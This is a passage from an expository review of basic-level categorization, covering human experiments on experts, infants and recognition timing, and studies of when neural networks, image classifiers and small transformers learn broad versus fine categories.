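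When naming pictures as quickly as possible, the experts used a narrow name such as "robin" or "beagle" on 57% of trials in their own field and 21% in the other field. Tanaka and Taylor excluded any picture from the other field that a participant couldn't name narrowly when asked, so not knowing the narrow names doesn't explain the difference.

In their own fields, birdwatchers gave the species on 74% of trials, while dog experts gave the breed on only 40%. Tanaka and Taylor attribute this difference to the fact that birdwatchers mostly identify species at a glance, whereas dog experts tend to train, groom and breed one or two kinds of dog. Only one of the dog experts had worked directly with the breeds in the pictures.

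The experts' attribute lists, which were evidence against category utility, also show some of what they knew about narrow categories. Birdwatchers gave an average of 5.1 behaviours for a species such as "robin" that they had not given for "bird", while dog experts gave 3.2. In a verification task, experts confirmed narrow names in their own field as fast as basic ones. A rough impression of the picture wasn't enough for this, because a false name was always at the same level as the true one, such as "crow" for a robin.

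As people learn more about a subject, they may become as fast with narrower categories as with basic-level ones, rather than replacing one level with the other. Tanaka and Taylor's experts were equally fast at the two levels. In 1997, Johnson and Mervis compared people with different amounts of expertise and found that the original basic level remained privileged even in experts.

Some narrow categories are quick for everyone. People confirm that a penguin is a penguin faster than that it is a bird. In 1985 Murphy and Brownell explained this by arguing that "penguin" is informative and also distinctive, because penguins don't look like other birds, while "robin" is only informative. Psychologists have also listed poodles among these exceptions, so "dog" may not be the quickest name for a poodle.

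Faces are another exception, perhaps because nearly everyone is an expert on them. In 2001 Tanaka reported that people identify a celebrity by name as quickly as they confirm that the picture shows a human. The result depends on which other faces are in the test. When 52 students saw only similar-looking actresses and singers, they confirmed "human" faster than the individual names, but with a more varied set of celebrities they confirmed the names faster. Demi Moore and Britney Spears appeared in both sets, and students took longer to confirm their names when the other faces were similar.

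A network trained on thousands of photographs with breed labels has had training closer to an expert's than a student's. If it does as well with "beagle" as with "dog", it may still resemble a person with the same experience. An average over many pictures can also be misleading, because it may show an advantage for "bird" even if pictures of penguins show an advantage for "penguin".

### Infants

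Rosch and colleagues found that three-year-olds could match two cats much more reliably than a cat and a dog, which suggests that children acquire basic categories first. Vanmarcke and colleagues recount that Mandler and McDonough concluded the opposite from imitation experiments with much younger children, in which an experimenter acts out a small event with toys and the child copies it. Infants 9 to 14 months old already seemed to treat animals and vehicles as different kinds of thing. On this view, children first learn something true of animals in general, such as that they drink, and only later connect barking with dogs.

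When the infants had to choose between several animals, though, they preferred the kind that the experimenter had used. They could apparently tell a dog from another animal by sight while still expecting all animals to behave in similar ways.

This may explain part of the conflict with the sorting results. A child can know that dogs and birds both drink without understanding why an experimenter would want their pictures in one pile. The infant results also mean that networks need not learn to separate categories in the same order that children learn to name them.

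### Stages or accumulating evidence

If people enter a stored hierarchy at the basic level, they recognize a robin in stages, first as a "bird" and only then as an "animal" or a "robin". In 1984 Jolicoeur, Gluck and Kosslyn introduced the term "entry level" for the category a person reaches first. This is usually the basic-level category, but it can be "penguin" for a penguin, and perhaps "robin" for a birdwatcher. The stage account is therefore compatible with the effects of expertise and unusual members. It is much harder to reconcile with the rapid tasks, because a person who has to reach "dog" before "animal" can't be faster at "animal".

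The best evidence that recognition happens in stages came from Grill-Spector and Kanwisher, who reported in 2005 that people recognise an object's basic category as soon as they can detect that any object is there. But Macé and colleagues point out that the alternatives were easy to rule out, because when the target was a dog, the only other animals were birds and fish. Bowers and Jones later found that people are faster and more accurate at separating dogs from buses than dogs from cats.

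A 2009 experiment by Mack and four colleagues also counts against stages, even at the lower two levels. People had to respond at a signal, which came at varying delays after the picture. Their accuracy rose above chance at the same moment for basic and narrow categories, then increased faster for basic ones. If people had to finish recognising "bird" before they could start on "robin", accuracy should have risen above chance earlier for basic categories.

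The main alternative is that people gradually accumulate evidence and respond once they have enough. On this account, people are quick to categorise something as a "bird" because evidence for it builds up quickly, and the process needs no fixed order. This fits the finding that similar alternatives make the decision harder, since a bear provides some evidence for "dog". It also fits experts, who get better evidence about species from the same picture. A very brief glimpse may provide only coarse visual properties, which favour "animal". The account doesn't explain why an equally brief glimpse favours the basic level when the target keeps changing. It also needs a separate theory of why evidence for "bird" normally builds up faster than evidence for "animal".

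### How one network can favour both levels

Rogers and Patterson (2007), in *Object categorization*, offered such a theory. They treat knowledge as patterns of activity across a network of simple units, with no stored hierarchy. A canary's pattern is very similar to a robin's, somewhat similar to a dog's and quite unlike a chair's. They attribute the basic-level advantage to how these similarities affect the learning of names. Close and Pothos (2012), in *Object Categorization*, explain the reasoning in detail.

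When the network learns to produce "bird" for a canary, the same change in its connections makes "bird" more likely for robins, which have similar patterns. That name is correct for robins too. Learning "canary" also makes "canary" more likely for robins, which is wrong, so further training has to undo some of the effect. Learning "animal" from a canary helps with robins, but much less with dogs and fish, whose patterns are different. The network therefore ends up with its strongest connections between bird-like patterns and the name "bird".

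When the network then receives a picture of a canary, its activity takes time to settle. At first, the pattern falls among those for animals but is not yet close to those for birds. This is enough to start activating "animal", which the network has learned to produce for a wide range of patterns. "Bird" stays inactive until the pattern gets closer to those for other birds, and then its strong connections make its activation rise steeply.

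"Bird" can start gaining activation later than "animal" and still reach the response threshold first. In a hypothetical example, "animal" starts at step 10 and gains 2 units of activation per step, while "bird" starts at step 15 and gains 5. If the network responds when a name reaches 50 units, "bird" reaches that level at step 25 and "animal" at step 35. But if the network has to answer at step 17, "animal" is the better guess because it has 14 units and "bird" has only 10.

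This implies that people should lose their basic-level advantage if they have to answer early enough. Rogers, Watling and colleagues (2005), in *A basic-level disadvantage for speeded category-verification*, tested this prediction on healthy adults who had shown the usual advantage without a deadline. After reading a category name, participants heard four evenly spaced beeps and had to respond exactly on the last one. The experimenters varied the interval between the picture's appearance and the last beep. As this interval got shorter, the advantage of basic over broad names disappeared and then reversed. At the shortest interval, 400 milliseconds less than their usual response time for basic names, people were reliably better with broad names like "animal" than with basic names. Close and Pothos note that neither the entry-level account nor Murphy and Brownell's explanation predicts this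 reversal.

The same theory applies to semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys people's knowledge of words and things. When damage slightly distorts the pattern of activity for a canary, the pattern may no longer produce "canary" but will still produce "bird". With more damage, it may end up nearer to the pattern for some other animal, and then only "animal" is still correct. Rogers and colleagues tested nine patients without time pressure. The two mildest cases still had the basic-level advantage, while the six most severe did reliably worse with basic names than with broad ones. The sample is small, but the theory gives the same explanation for these patients as for healthy adults who are hurried, which is that the pattern is too imprecise to produce "bird".

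Lu and Rogers (2016), in *A recurrent neural network for visual object recognition*, simulated the time course of categorization. In a recurrent network, activity can flow back to earlier units as well as forward. In their model, visual and verbal layers exchange activity with a shared semantic layer, where animals of the same kind have similar patterns. The model showed a basic-level advantage with long presentations, but with brief ones it could classify pictures at the broad level but not the basic level.

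Many researchers had taken very fast "animal" responses as evidence that visual recognition is largely feed-forward, with activity passing through the brain in one direction. In *An interactive model accounts for both ultra-rapid superordinate classification and basic-level advantage*, Lu and Rogers argue that this doesn't follow, since a fully recurrent model produces the same behaviour. Their model also reproduced the finding that researchers can read an object's category only briefly from scalp recordings, which blur activity over space, but for much longer from electrodes on the brain itself.

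The simulation is weaker evidence about why the basic level is special. Lu and Rogers trained the model to produce basic names more often than broad ones, so practice may account for some of its advantage with "dog", whereas word frequency didn't explain the preference of Rosch's students. Close and Pothos report that they can also derive the human reversals without a network of this kind, using a model that selects whichever grouping gives the shortest description of the similarities between items. But their model doesn't describe the steps a person goes through to recognise something, so it may be compatible with the network account.

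Brain recordings are a more direct test of whether "animal" comes first, and the evidence conflicts. Dehaqani, Vahabie and Esteky (2016) found that neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, represent middle-level categories such as human faces earlier than broader or narrower ones. However, *Object Categorization in Finer Levels Relies More on Higher Spatial Frequencies* cites an experiment in which people's eye movements after 120 milliseconds were accurate for broad categories but still near chance for basic ones.

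The effect of changing targets is a problem for the network account too. In Lu and Rogers's simulations, a brief presentation favours the broad level. This matches people who look for the same target throughout, but not people whose target changes level between trials. One possible explanation is that people can keep processing a picture after it vanishes, and may only answer early when the target is already familiar. The beep experiment fits this idea, because participants read a new category name before each picture and still did better with "animal" when they had to answer early.

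## The order in which networks learn broad and fine categories

During training, networks tend to learn to separate broad categories before narrow ones, and middle-level categories such as "bird" do not usually overtake broader ones such as "animal". By contrast, when a trained network processes a single picture, it can start to activate "animal" before "bird" and still reach "bird" first. For very simple networks, a formula gives the exact order of learning based on how strongly attributes go together in the training data. Large image classifiers seem to follow the same order.

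### Animals before birds

Timothy Rogers and James McClelland studied a small network that David Rumelhart had designed to learn facts about living things. Its input is an item and a relation, such as "canary" and "can", and it has to produce every correct ending, such as "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". The connections start out weak and random, so at first the network represents all the items in much the same way. During training, its internal patterns for animals diverge from those for plants. The patterns for birds then diverge from those for fish, and the patterns for trees from those for flowers. The patterns for individual kinds, such as robin and canary, diverge last.

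In *A PDP Theory of Semantic Cognition*, a chapter of their book on the model (PDP stands for "parallel distributed processing"), Rogers and McClelland argue that the network does not need category names to learn the hierarchy. The training facts include such names, for example that a canary is a bird, but the model treats them like any other fact. The hierarchy comes from the way attributes occur together. When Rumelhart gave the network only the fact that a sparrow is a bird, it inferred that sparrows have wings and feathers and can fly, because the pattern it settled on resembled those for robin and canary. It would settle on a similar pattern if given the facts that an unfamiliar thing has wings and flies.

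In *A Parallel Distributed Processing approach to semantic cognition*, Rogers and McClelland report the same order in infants, who at first distinguish only broad categories and later make subtler distinctions.

The model has a separate input unit for each item, so before training a rose is as different from a daisy as from a salmon. Rogers and McClelland acknowledge that this is a problem for things people recognise by sight, where resemblance matters from the start. In *Extending the Rogers and McClelland Model of Semantic Cognition*, Jain, Lake and Gureckis set out to make the model work from raw pixels instead.

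### Why strong patterns come first

A simulation can show that a network separates animals from plants first, but not which property of the data causes this. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, simplified the model until they could solve it with pen and paper. Their network has two layers of adjustable weights and is linear, meaning each layer only multiplies its inputs by the weights and adds up the results. Given an item, it predicts the item's attributes. After each example, training changes the weights slightly to reduce the squared error.

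If each weight change is small, the network sees many examples before the changes add up to much, so its learning depends on the whole table of items and attributes. The singular value decomposition rewrites such a table as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern has a score for every item and a score for every attribute, and its singular value is its overall strength. Saxe and colleagues use a table with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One pattern gives the two animals positive scores and the two plants negative ones, with a positive score for "can move" and a negative score for "has roots". A weaker pattern separates the canary from the salmon, and another separates the oak from the rose. There is also a pattern for what all four have in common.

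The network learns each pattern separately. Let c be the strength with which the first layer transmits a pattern, and d the strength with which the second layer does. The network's predictions then contain the pattern at strength a = c × d, and training should bring a up to the pattern's singular value, s. The amount still missing is s − a. A change in the first layer affects the output only through the second, so training changes c in proportion to d × (s − a), and likewise changes d in proportion to c × (s − a). If c and d start out small and equal, the combined strength follows

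τ × da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. The solution, starting from strength a₀, is

a(t) = s × e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

This curve is S-shaped. At first a is close to zero, so it hardly grows. It then grows like money at compound interest, with a higher rate for stronger patterns, and it levels off as the missing amount shrinks. The time to get from a small strength ε to within ε of the final value is about

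t ≈ (τ/s) × ln(s/ε)

The logarithm changes slowly, so the learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s, and a pattern twice as strong takes about half as long to learn. If the weights start out very small, the network makes almost no visible progress for most of this time, then learns the pattern abruptly.

A one-layer network has only one weight for each pattern, so no second weight multiplies its growth. The learned strength b of a pattern follows τ × db/dt = s − b, so starting from zero it is b(t) = s × (1 − e^(−t/τ)). A stronger pattern grows faster but has proportionally further to go, so all patterns reach half of their final strength at the same time, and 95% at the same time. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes the same contrast, with the singular values in a one-layer network determining each pattern's final strength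 but not how fast it gets there. A second layer changes only the order in which a linear network learns the patterns, since one layer could represent the same final predictions.

A two-layer network makes a characteristic mistake between two abrupt changes. When it has learned to tell animals from plants but not birds from fish, it predicts the average of the animals' properties for every animal. In the table with four items, it predicts "can fly" with a strength of about one half for both the salmon and the canary. The prediction for the salmon later falls back to zero. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children who believe that worms have bones, although nobody has told them so. The one-layer network does not make such errors, because each of its predictions moves steadily towards the correct value.

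A network may also fail to learn narrow distinctions at all. If its middle layer has fewer units than the data has patterns, it can learn only the strongest ones. Random variation in the data can also hide a small category. Saxe and colleagues analysed categories that do not overlap, in which K_o objects tend to share K_f attributes, among N_o objects and N_f attributes altogether. An attribute of the category occurs with probability p in its members, while everything else in the table occurs with probability q. The network recovers the category only if its coherence is above 1:

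C = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × K_o × K_f / √(N_o × N_f)

Suppose the first factor is 1 and there are 1,000 objects and 1,600 attributes. A category of 40 objects that share 40 attributes has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it. A category of 20 objects that share 20 attributes has a coherence of 0.32, and the network cannot distinguish it from chance. A narrower category has fewer members, so it needs more shared attributes, or more reliable ones, to exceed this threshold.

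### Learning order and category utility disagree

The set of fictitious tools used to test category utility also gives a clear result on the order of learning. It has eight kinds of tool. Two tools of the same kind share 5 attributes, two different kinds of hammer share 4, a hammer and a brick share 1 (both are pounders), and a hammer and a knife share none.

In a hierarchy as regular as this one, Saxe and colleagues compute the singular values directly from such similarities. They add up any item's similarity to every member of its own category, including itself, and subtract its similarity to every member of one neighbouring category at the same level. The singular value is the square root of the result.

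- For pounders against cutters, a hammer scores 5 + 4 + 1 + 1 within its category and 0 outside it, which gives 11.
- For hammers against bricks, it scores 5 + 4 within and 1 + 1 outside, which gives 7.
- For one kind of hammer against the other, it scores 5 within and 4 outside, which gives 1.

The relative singular values are therefore √11, √7 and 1. The table below treats these as the actual values and sets ε to 0.01.

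| Distinction | Singular value | Learning time, two layers | Learning time, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pounders from cutters | 3.32 | 1.75τ | 5.80τ |
| Hammers from bricks, knives from pizza cutters | 2.65 | 2.11τ | 5.58τ |
| One kind of each tool from the other | 1.00 | 4.61τ | 4.61τ |

The two-layer network learns the broad distinction first, the basic one soon afterwards and the narrow one much later. The one-layer network's times differ slightly in the opposite direction, but only because ε is a fixed distance from the final strength and stronger patterns must grow more to come within it. If a distinction counts as learned at 95% of its final strength, the one-layer network takes about 3τ for all three.

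Category utility, however, was highest for the basic level. The two measures disagree because category utility includes everything a person can infer from the word "hammer", including that the thing is a pounder, while the singular value covers only the extra step from "pounder" to "hammer". For these tools the relation is exact. Before averaging, the total category utilities of the three levels were 1.38, 3.13 and 3.63. Multiplied by eight, the number of kinds of tool, they are 11, 25 and 29. The first total is the 11 for pounders against cutters, the second adds 7 for each of the two basic distinctions, and the third adds 1 for each of the four narrow ones. The basic level scores highest only after averaging over categories. Training has no equivalent of this step, since it does not penalize the network for each category it distinguishes.

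Limiting the number of middle units does restrict how many distinctions the network can learn. With four units, it could learn what all the tools have in common, the difference between pounders and cutters, and the two basic-level distinctions. It would then distinguish tools only down to the basic level, so it would never tell the two kinds of hammer apart. But it would still learn "pounder" before "hammer".

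### What would put the basic level first

Giving the basic categories more attributes of their own does not reverse the order. With 30 attributes for each basic category instead of 3, the results are 65 for the broad level and 61 for the basic level, instead of 11 and 7. The two levels are proportionally closer, but the broad distinction is still learned first, because every attribute that marks a hammer also helps to separate pounders from cutters. Adding a basic-level name does not reverse the order either, if a name counts as one more attribute.

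Saxe and colleagues show that a network can learn basic categories first if those within the same superordinate category have negative similarity, meaning that the attributes of one tend to be absent from the other. In the tool example, this means changing the similarity between a hammer and a brick from 1 to −1. The sum for pounders against cutters becomes 5 + 4 − 1 − 1 = 7, and the sum for hammers against bricks becomes 5 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 11. The singular values are now √7, √11 and 1, and the network learns the basic distinctions first. With the same change one level further down, it would learn the subordinate distinctions first.

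A count of shared attributes can't be negative, so a negative similarity requires another way of scoring, such as +1 for an attribute that is present and −1 for one that is absent. Another common method is to subtract each attribute's average. For the original tools, this lowers the similarity between a hammer and a brick from 1 to about −0.4. The broad distinction still comes first, because the similarity between a hammer and a knife falls by the same amount, from 0 to about −1.4. The formula implies a simpler condition for any regular hierarchy. The basic level comes first only if members of different basic categories are less similar when they belong to the same superordinate category than when they don't. For example, a hammer would have to be less similar to a brick than to a knife.

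This condition is hard to believe for animals. Birds and fish both move, eat and have eyes, unlike oaks, so birds should resemble fish more than they resemble trees. Yet people treat "bird" and "fish" as basic categories. The condition is more plausible for things that people group by use. A real hammer has a handle, like a knife but unlike a brick. The corrected lists of Rosch and colleagues contained no attributes for "furniture", and if chairs were no more like lamps than like hammers, the formula would predict a tie between the two levels. For "chair" to have a clear lead, chairs would have to be less like lamps than like things that aren't furniture.

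When Saxe and colleagues generated data to imitate evolution, the network always learned the broad distinctions first. In their model of evolution, each attribute starts with a random value at the top of a family tree and has a small chance of changing along every branch, so items that separated recently have more in common. This model probably describes animals better than furniture. If every branch divides into the same number of smaller ones, learning time grows exponentially with depth in the tree.

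The singular values also depend on the whole table, much as category utility depends on which other categories are being compared. Saxe and colleagues added one attribute, such as being brightly coloured, to the canary and the rose in their four-item table. The two broadest patterns stayed similar, but the narrower ones now grouped the canary with the rose and the salmon with the oak, even though the salmon's attributes had not changed.

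Saxe and colleagues do not think their theory contradicts the human results. They point out that researchers usually find the basic-level advantage in naming tasks with older participants, whereas the progression from broad to narrow describes how infants learn to distinguish things before they can speak. They add that people hear some names more often than others, which may contribute to the basic-level advantage.

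This removes much of the conflict, but not all of it. The three-year-olds in the sorting experiments of Rosch and colleagues didn't have to name anything, yet they matched two cats far more reliably than they matched a cat with a dog. Saxe and colleagues also concede that people often learn basic categories first in experiments with artificial categories, where every name is equally frequent. But those people were learning names for objects they could already tell apart. The theory describes how a network that starts with almost no knowledge comes to represent such differences, and its solution doesn't hold for a network that already knows a lot when training begins.

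### Broad categories in image classifiers

Image classifiers, unlike this model, are nonlinear, and the structure of their data is almost the reverse. In the linear model, the inputs are all equally different and the hierarchy is in the attributes the network has to predict. A typical classifier has to predict one label out of many, and the correct output for a poodle is as different from the output for a beagle as from the output for a bus, so any hierarchy has to come from the pictures. The formula therefore doesn't apply directly, though the general idea still might.

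Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, tested whether such classifiers also learn broad categories first. They trained four networks on ImageNet (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, MobileNet-V3 and ViT-B/16). All four learned to choose among 1,000 specific classes, such as "tabby cat", without labels for broader categories. After each epoch, or pass through the training pictures, Malashin and colleagues used WordNet to convert each answer into a broader category. A network that calls a beagle a poodle gives the wrong class but the right broad category, "animal".

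Under this scoring, a network always does at least as well on broad categories as on specific classes, even if it has learned nothing about the broad ones. With only three categories, a wrong class often falls into the right category by luck. Malashin and colleagues therefore compared the real categories, which were artifacts (522 classes), animals (398) and other things (80), with random groups of classes of the same sizes. They also measured accuracy as a share of the network's best accuracy, so that an easy category would not look like a quickly learned one.

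ResNet-50 reached 95% of its best accuracy on the real categories after 6 epochs, but took 64 epochs on the random ones. Its final accuracy was 97.7% on the real categories, 87.6% on the random ones and 79% on the specific classes. The other three networks also learned the real categories much sooner than the random ones. Early in training, then, a network's mistakes already tend to stay within the right broad category, although accuracy on the real categories kept improving slightly until the end.

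Malashin and colleagues also divided just the animal classes into 2 to 18 groups, which gives some idea of whether ResNet-50 favours a middle level.

| Number of animal groups | Epochs to 95% of best accuracy, real groups | The same, random groups | Random divided by real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 46 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 12 | 96 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 13 | 105 | 8.1 |
| 7 | 20 | 109 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 25 | 114 | 4.6 |
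| 18 | 48 | 114 | 2.4 |

The network took longer to learn the categories each time the animals were divided into more groups, so there is no sign that it learns intermediate categories first. The advantage over random groups is slightly larger at 4 groups than at any other number, but 4 groups of animals are still much broader than "dog" or "bird".

However, these groups do not properly test the basic level. The 18 groups include "reptile", "domestic cat" and "terrier", which most people would place at three different levels. Malashin and colleagues formed the groups partly to keep their sizes similar, not to match the words people use. The similarity of the alternatives also changes with the number of groups, as it did between levels in the rapid experiments with people. Testing for a basic-level advantage in learning would require scoring a network on "animal", "dog" and "poodle" with equally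 similar alternatives at each level. The existing curves do rule out a large advantage for the middle level that appears regardless of how the levels are defined.

The result does not depend on the careful grouping. When Malashin and colleagues took 72 categories of very unequal size straight from one level of WordNet, ResNet-50 needed 31 epochs to learn them and 114 to learn random ones. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-100, a set of small images with 20 broad categories of five classes each. It also appeared when they fine-tuned a language model to sort short texts into 14 classes, although that model had already been trained on a lot of text.

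Their explanation is close to that of Saxe and colleagues. Classes in the same broad category share many visual properties, so the parts of the network that detect these properties are active more often and get more training. This agrees with earlier findings that networks learn simple and frequent patterns first, a tendency known as simplicity bias.

Malashin and colleagues also tested two other explanations. One was that broad categories might come first because they need only simple processing, which the early layers of a network could do. They tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity to find out what information it contains. The probes did better on later layers than on earlier ones for both broad categories and specific classes. Throughout training, the middle layers were worse than the top layer at telling animals from artifacts.

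The other possibility is that broad categories depend on coarse visual information, such as overall shape, which the network might learn to use before fine detail. A similar explanation has been proposed for why people recognise an animal so quickly in a very brief glimpse. Malashin and colleagues tested this by blurring the pictures and comparing networks from early and late in training. If the explanation were right, blurring should have done less harm to broad categorization early on, but it did not. The order in which these networks learn categories therefore does not seem to come from relying on coarse information early in training, though this does not rule out the explanation for people.

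All four networks learned from the same thousand specific labels. Other labels may produce a different representation, not just a coarser version of the same one. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) found this with a network trained on only four labels.

### How the hierarchy fades late in training

A network that learns broad categories first may not keep them visible in its internal representation. Malashin and colleagues compared the distance between each pair of classes inside ResNet-50 with the number of steps between them in WordNet. The correlation rose quickly over the first five epochs, reached about 0.6 in the top layers near the middle of training, and then started to fall.

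The fall is what one would expect from neural collapse, which can happen when training continues until a classifier makes almost no mistakes on its training pictures. In the layer just before the output, the pictures of each class move towards a single point, and these points spread out until they are all equally far from one another. In a complete collapse, a poodle would be as far from a beagle as from a bus, so nothing in that layer would show that the first two are both dogs.

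To produce this state, Malashin and colleagues trained a larger network, ResNet-152, for 350 epochs without the usual random changes to the pictures. They checked for neural collapse in both the three broad categories and the thousand classes. Some signs of collapse appeared earlier for the broad categories. For example, the network's answers came to match the nearest category average sooner. But the broad categories did not spread out evenly in the way complete collapse requires.

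Even for the specific classes, the collapse was incomplete. Individual pictures seemed to have lost their place in the hierarchy, but the class averages still had a recognisable arrangement at the last epoch, with related classes near each other. There was no collapse on new pictures, or when training included the usual random changes to the pictures, so most practical classifiers probably keep much of the hierarchy. Still, describing a network's representation as "dog" or "animal" may fit it better halfway through training than at the end, even though the finished network is more accurate at both levels.

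### Abstract patterns first in language models

Language models learn from sequences of words, without pictures or lists of attributes. A model could begin with particular words and generalise from them later, or it could start with very general patterns and restrict them later. Some researchers think that children learn grammar by generalising from particular words. On their view, a child first learns how to use "kick", then notices that other verbs work similarly, and only later forms a general pattern for verbs with an object.

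Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, compared these possibilities with an artificial language. Every sentence contains a word from each of four 40-word categories, in the order M, N, P, Q, with a meaningless extra word at the beginning or end. N, P and Q divide into halves that have to match, so a word from the first half of N can occur only with words from the first halves of P and Q. The halves of P and Q divide again into matching quarters. The language thus has broad, middle and narrow categories, and a model can learn all three levels just by predicting the next word.

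Wang and colleagues trained a hundred very small transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots. Each had one layer, but a transformer layer passes its input through several sets of weights in succession, so the result for one-layer linear networks does not apply. In a separate run they examined closely, the words had separated into the broad categories by training step 24,000, into halves by step 69,000 and into quarters by step 134,000.

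For the hundred models, Wang and colleagues hid the Q word and measured the probability each model gave to the correct category, half and quarter. The probability rose first at the broad level, then at the middle and then at the narrow. This order is partly unavoidable, because the probability of a category can never be lower than the probability of one of its parts. Cue validity favours broad categories for much the same reason. Unlike the study of image classifiers, this one had no random groups for comparison.

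The models' mistakes are better evidence. After 15,000 steps, the 40 words that one model ranked highest for the hidden position were exactly the 40 words of Q. But the model mixed words from Q's four quarters, ranking some that could never occur in that sentence above some that could. It had learned the category but not yet its parts. Like the linear network that predicts that a salmon can fly, it wrongly extended what was true of some members to the whole category, but not beyond it.

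The broad level may have come first because the language offers more evidence for it. Every sentence shows the order of the four categories. A model can identify the correct half of Q from either the N word or the P word, but the correct quarter only from the P word. Wang and colleagues got the same result when they changed the order of M, N and P, which rules out an effect of position but not of the amount of evidence. In the linear theory, too, the amount of evidence determines the order, and broad categories come first because they usually have more of it. A language with unusually strong links at the middle level would be a more direct test of whether abstractness itself matters.

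Large language models also learn in a fairly regular order, though this evidence is about skills, not categories. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked the performance of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 simple tasks during training. The models learned copying first and multi-step arithmetic late. They mostly learned separate skills before tasks that combine two of them, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81.

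None of these tasks involves classifying the same thing at several levels, so they don't reveal whether a model learns "animal" before "dog". They do show how much the criterion for having learned something can matter. Liu and colleagues found a consistent order across models when they recorded when each model reached a fixed accuracy, but not when they used a share of the model's own best accuracy. Malashin and colleagues used a share of the best accuracy for their image classifiers. A comparison of "animal", "dog" and "poodle" should therefore report both measures, because the level at which a model first reaches 80% accuracy may not be the level at which it first gets close to its best accuracy.

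## The effect of training a network on broad, basic or fine labels

The ImageNet classifiers that learned broad categories first were all trained on labels from a mixture of levels. Their 1,000 classes come from a 2012 competition and include 120 breeds of dog but no general "dog" class, along with basic-level classes such as "banana" and "hammer". If a network handles "beagle" better than "dog", that may be entirely because of its labels.

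Training labels can affect both a network's accuracy and how closely its internal representation resembles a person's. These effects need separate measurements, because a network can get better at naming breeds without getting closer to people's sense of which things are alike. To measure the resemblance, researchers usually compute how different the network's activity is for each pair of pictures in a set. They then check whether the pairs with the most different activity also look most different to people, or produce the most different brain activity.

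### A data set of basic-level names

*An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models* (Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced ecoset, a dataset of more than 1.5 million pictures in 565 basic-level categories. The researchers ranked English nouns by how often they occur in film and television subtitles and how concrete people consider them, then went through the top 3,500 by hand. They kept "dog" but dropped "terrier" and "animal", as well as parts of objects, such as "wheel", and compounds, such as "fire truck". Unlike the 2012 ImageNet classes, ecoset includes people, in the categories "man", "woman" and "child". The researchers decided which nouns were basic, with two outsiders checking the list, and acknowledge that such decisions are subjective.

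Mehrer and colleagues trained two kinds of network, one of them AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that neuroscientists often use. They trained ten copies of each kind on ecoset and ten on ImageNet. In two separate sets of brain scans, the last layers of the ecoset networks were more similar to activity in people's higher visual areas than those of the ImageNet networks. They also agreed better with how 16 people had arranged pictures of 92 objects on a screen by similarity. The share of variation in these arrangements that they explained was about a fifth larger. Mehrer and colleagues call the benefits modest.

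The benefits remained when Mehrer and colleagues cut both collections to 565 categories with matching numbers of pictures. That control doesn't isolate the effect of the labels' level, because the two collections still contained pictures of different things. Only 24% of ecoset's categories have a direct counterpart among the 2012 ImageNet classes. They suggest that the choice of categories and the use of basic-level labels may both have contributed.

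Training on basic labels also leaves much of a network's representation unchanged. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* compared two versions of AlexNet, one trained on ecoset and the other on ImageNet, using pictures that included objects shaped like animals. The two versions had very similar patterns of resemblance between their representations of the pictures.

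### Basic labels before fine ones

In *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition*, Panqu Wang and Garrison Cottrell tested whether learning basic categories first helps a network learn fine ones, as it might help children. They trained AlexNet on their 308 basic categories, then gave it 1,000 outputs and continued training it on all the ImageNet classes. They measured top-5 accuracy, which is how often the correct class is among the network's five best guesses.

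| Training before the final run on 1,000 classes | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.13% |
| The same 1,000 classes | 81.16% |
| 305 other categories, chosen at random from the WordNet tree | 81.17% |
| 308 basic categories | 81.48% |
| 308 basic categories, with their output weights copied | 82.14% |

About half of the two-point gain therefore comes from training for longer. Starting with basic categories adds only 0.32 points. The other 0.66 points come from copying output weights, so that the output for every breed of dog began with the weights the network had learned for "dog". The network could then start by treating all the breeds as dogs and learn only the differences between them. Copying weights from "animal" might have helped too, but Wang and Cottrell did not test broad categories.

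Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023), in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, also trained networks on basic categories before fine ones, but varied the sharpness of the pictures. Newborns see poorly, and blurring removes details but keeps the overall shape, which Rosch and colleagues had found to be similar within a basic category. The networks learned ecoset's categories for 300 epochs. For some networks, the pictures started out blurred and became sharp over the first 50 epochs. All the networks then learned the ImageNet classes from sharp pictures.

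The blurred start made the networks more accurate on ecoset, and later on both the basic and the fine classes of ImageNet. But this happened only with black-and-white pictures, and it largely depended on omitting the standard schedule for changing the size of the weight adjustments during training. Every network that had begun with ecoset did better on ImageNet than one trained from scratch, which is unsurprising after so much extra training. None of the networks began with broad or fine labels, so the experiment provides evidence about blur but little evidence about the effect of label level.

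### Learning what "dax" means

Basic labels improve accuracy only slightly, but their effect on similarity to people can be larger. Children often hear the same animal called both "dog" and "Dalmatian". *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (Peterson, Soulos and colleagues, 2018) imitated this by giving each ImageNet picture a fine label and one of Wang and Cottrell's 308 basic labels. One network learned only the fine labels and another only the basic ones. Two more began with one set of labels, and then the researchers retrained their last layers on both sets.

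People rated how similar 120 pictures were, taken two at a time. The network trained on fine labels explained 38% of the variation in these ratings, and the one trained on basic labels explained 57%. Adding basic labels to a network that had started with fine ones also gave 57%. Adding fine labels to one that had started with basic ones gave only 41%, so the labels that came second seem to have mattered more. The network trained on basic labels also separated natural things from artificial ones, although none of its labels marked that distinction.

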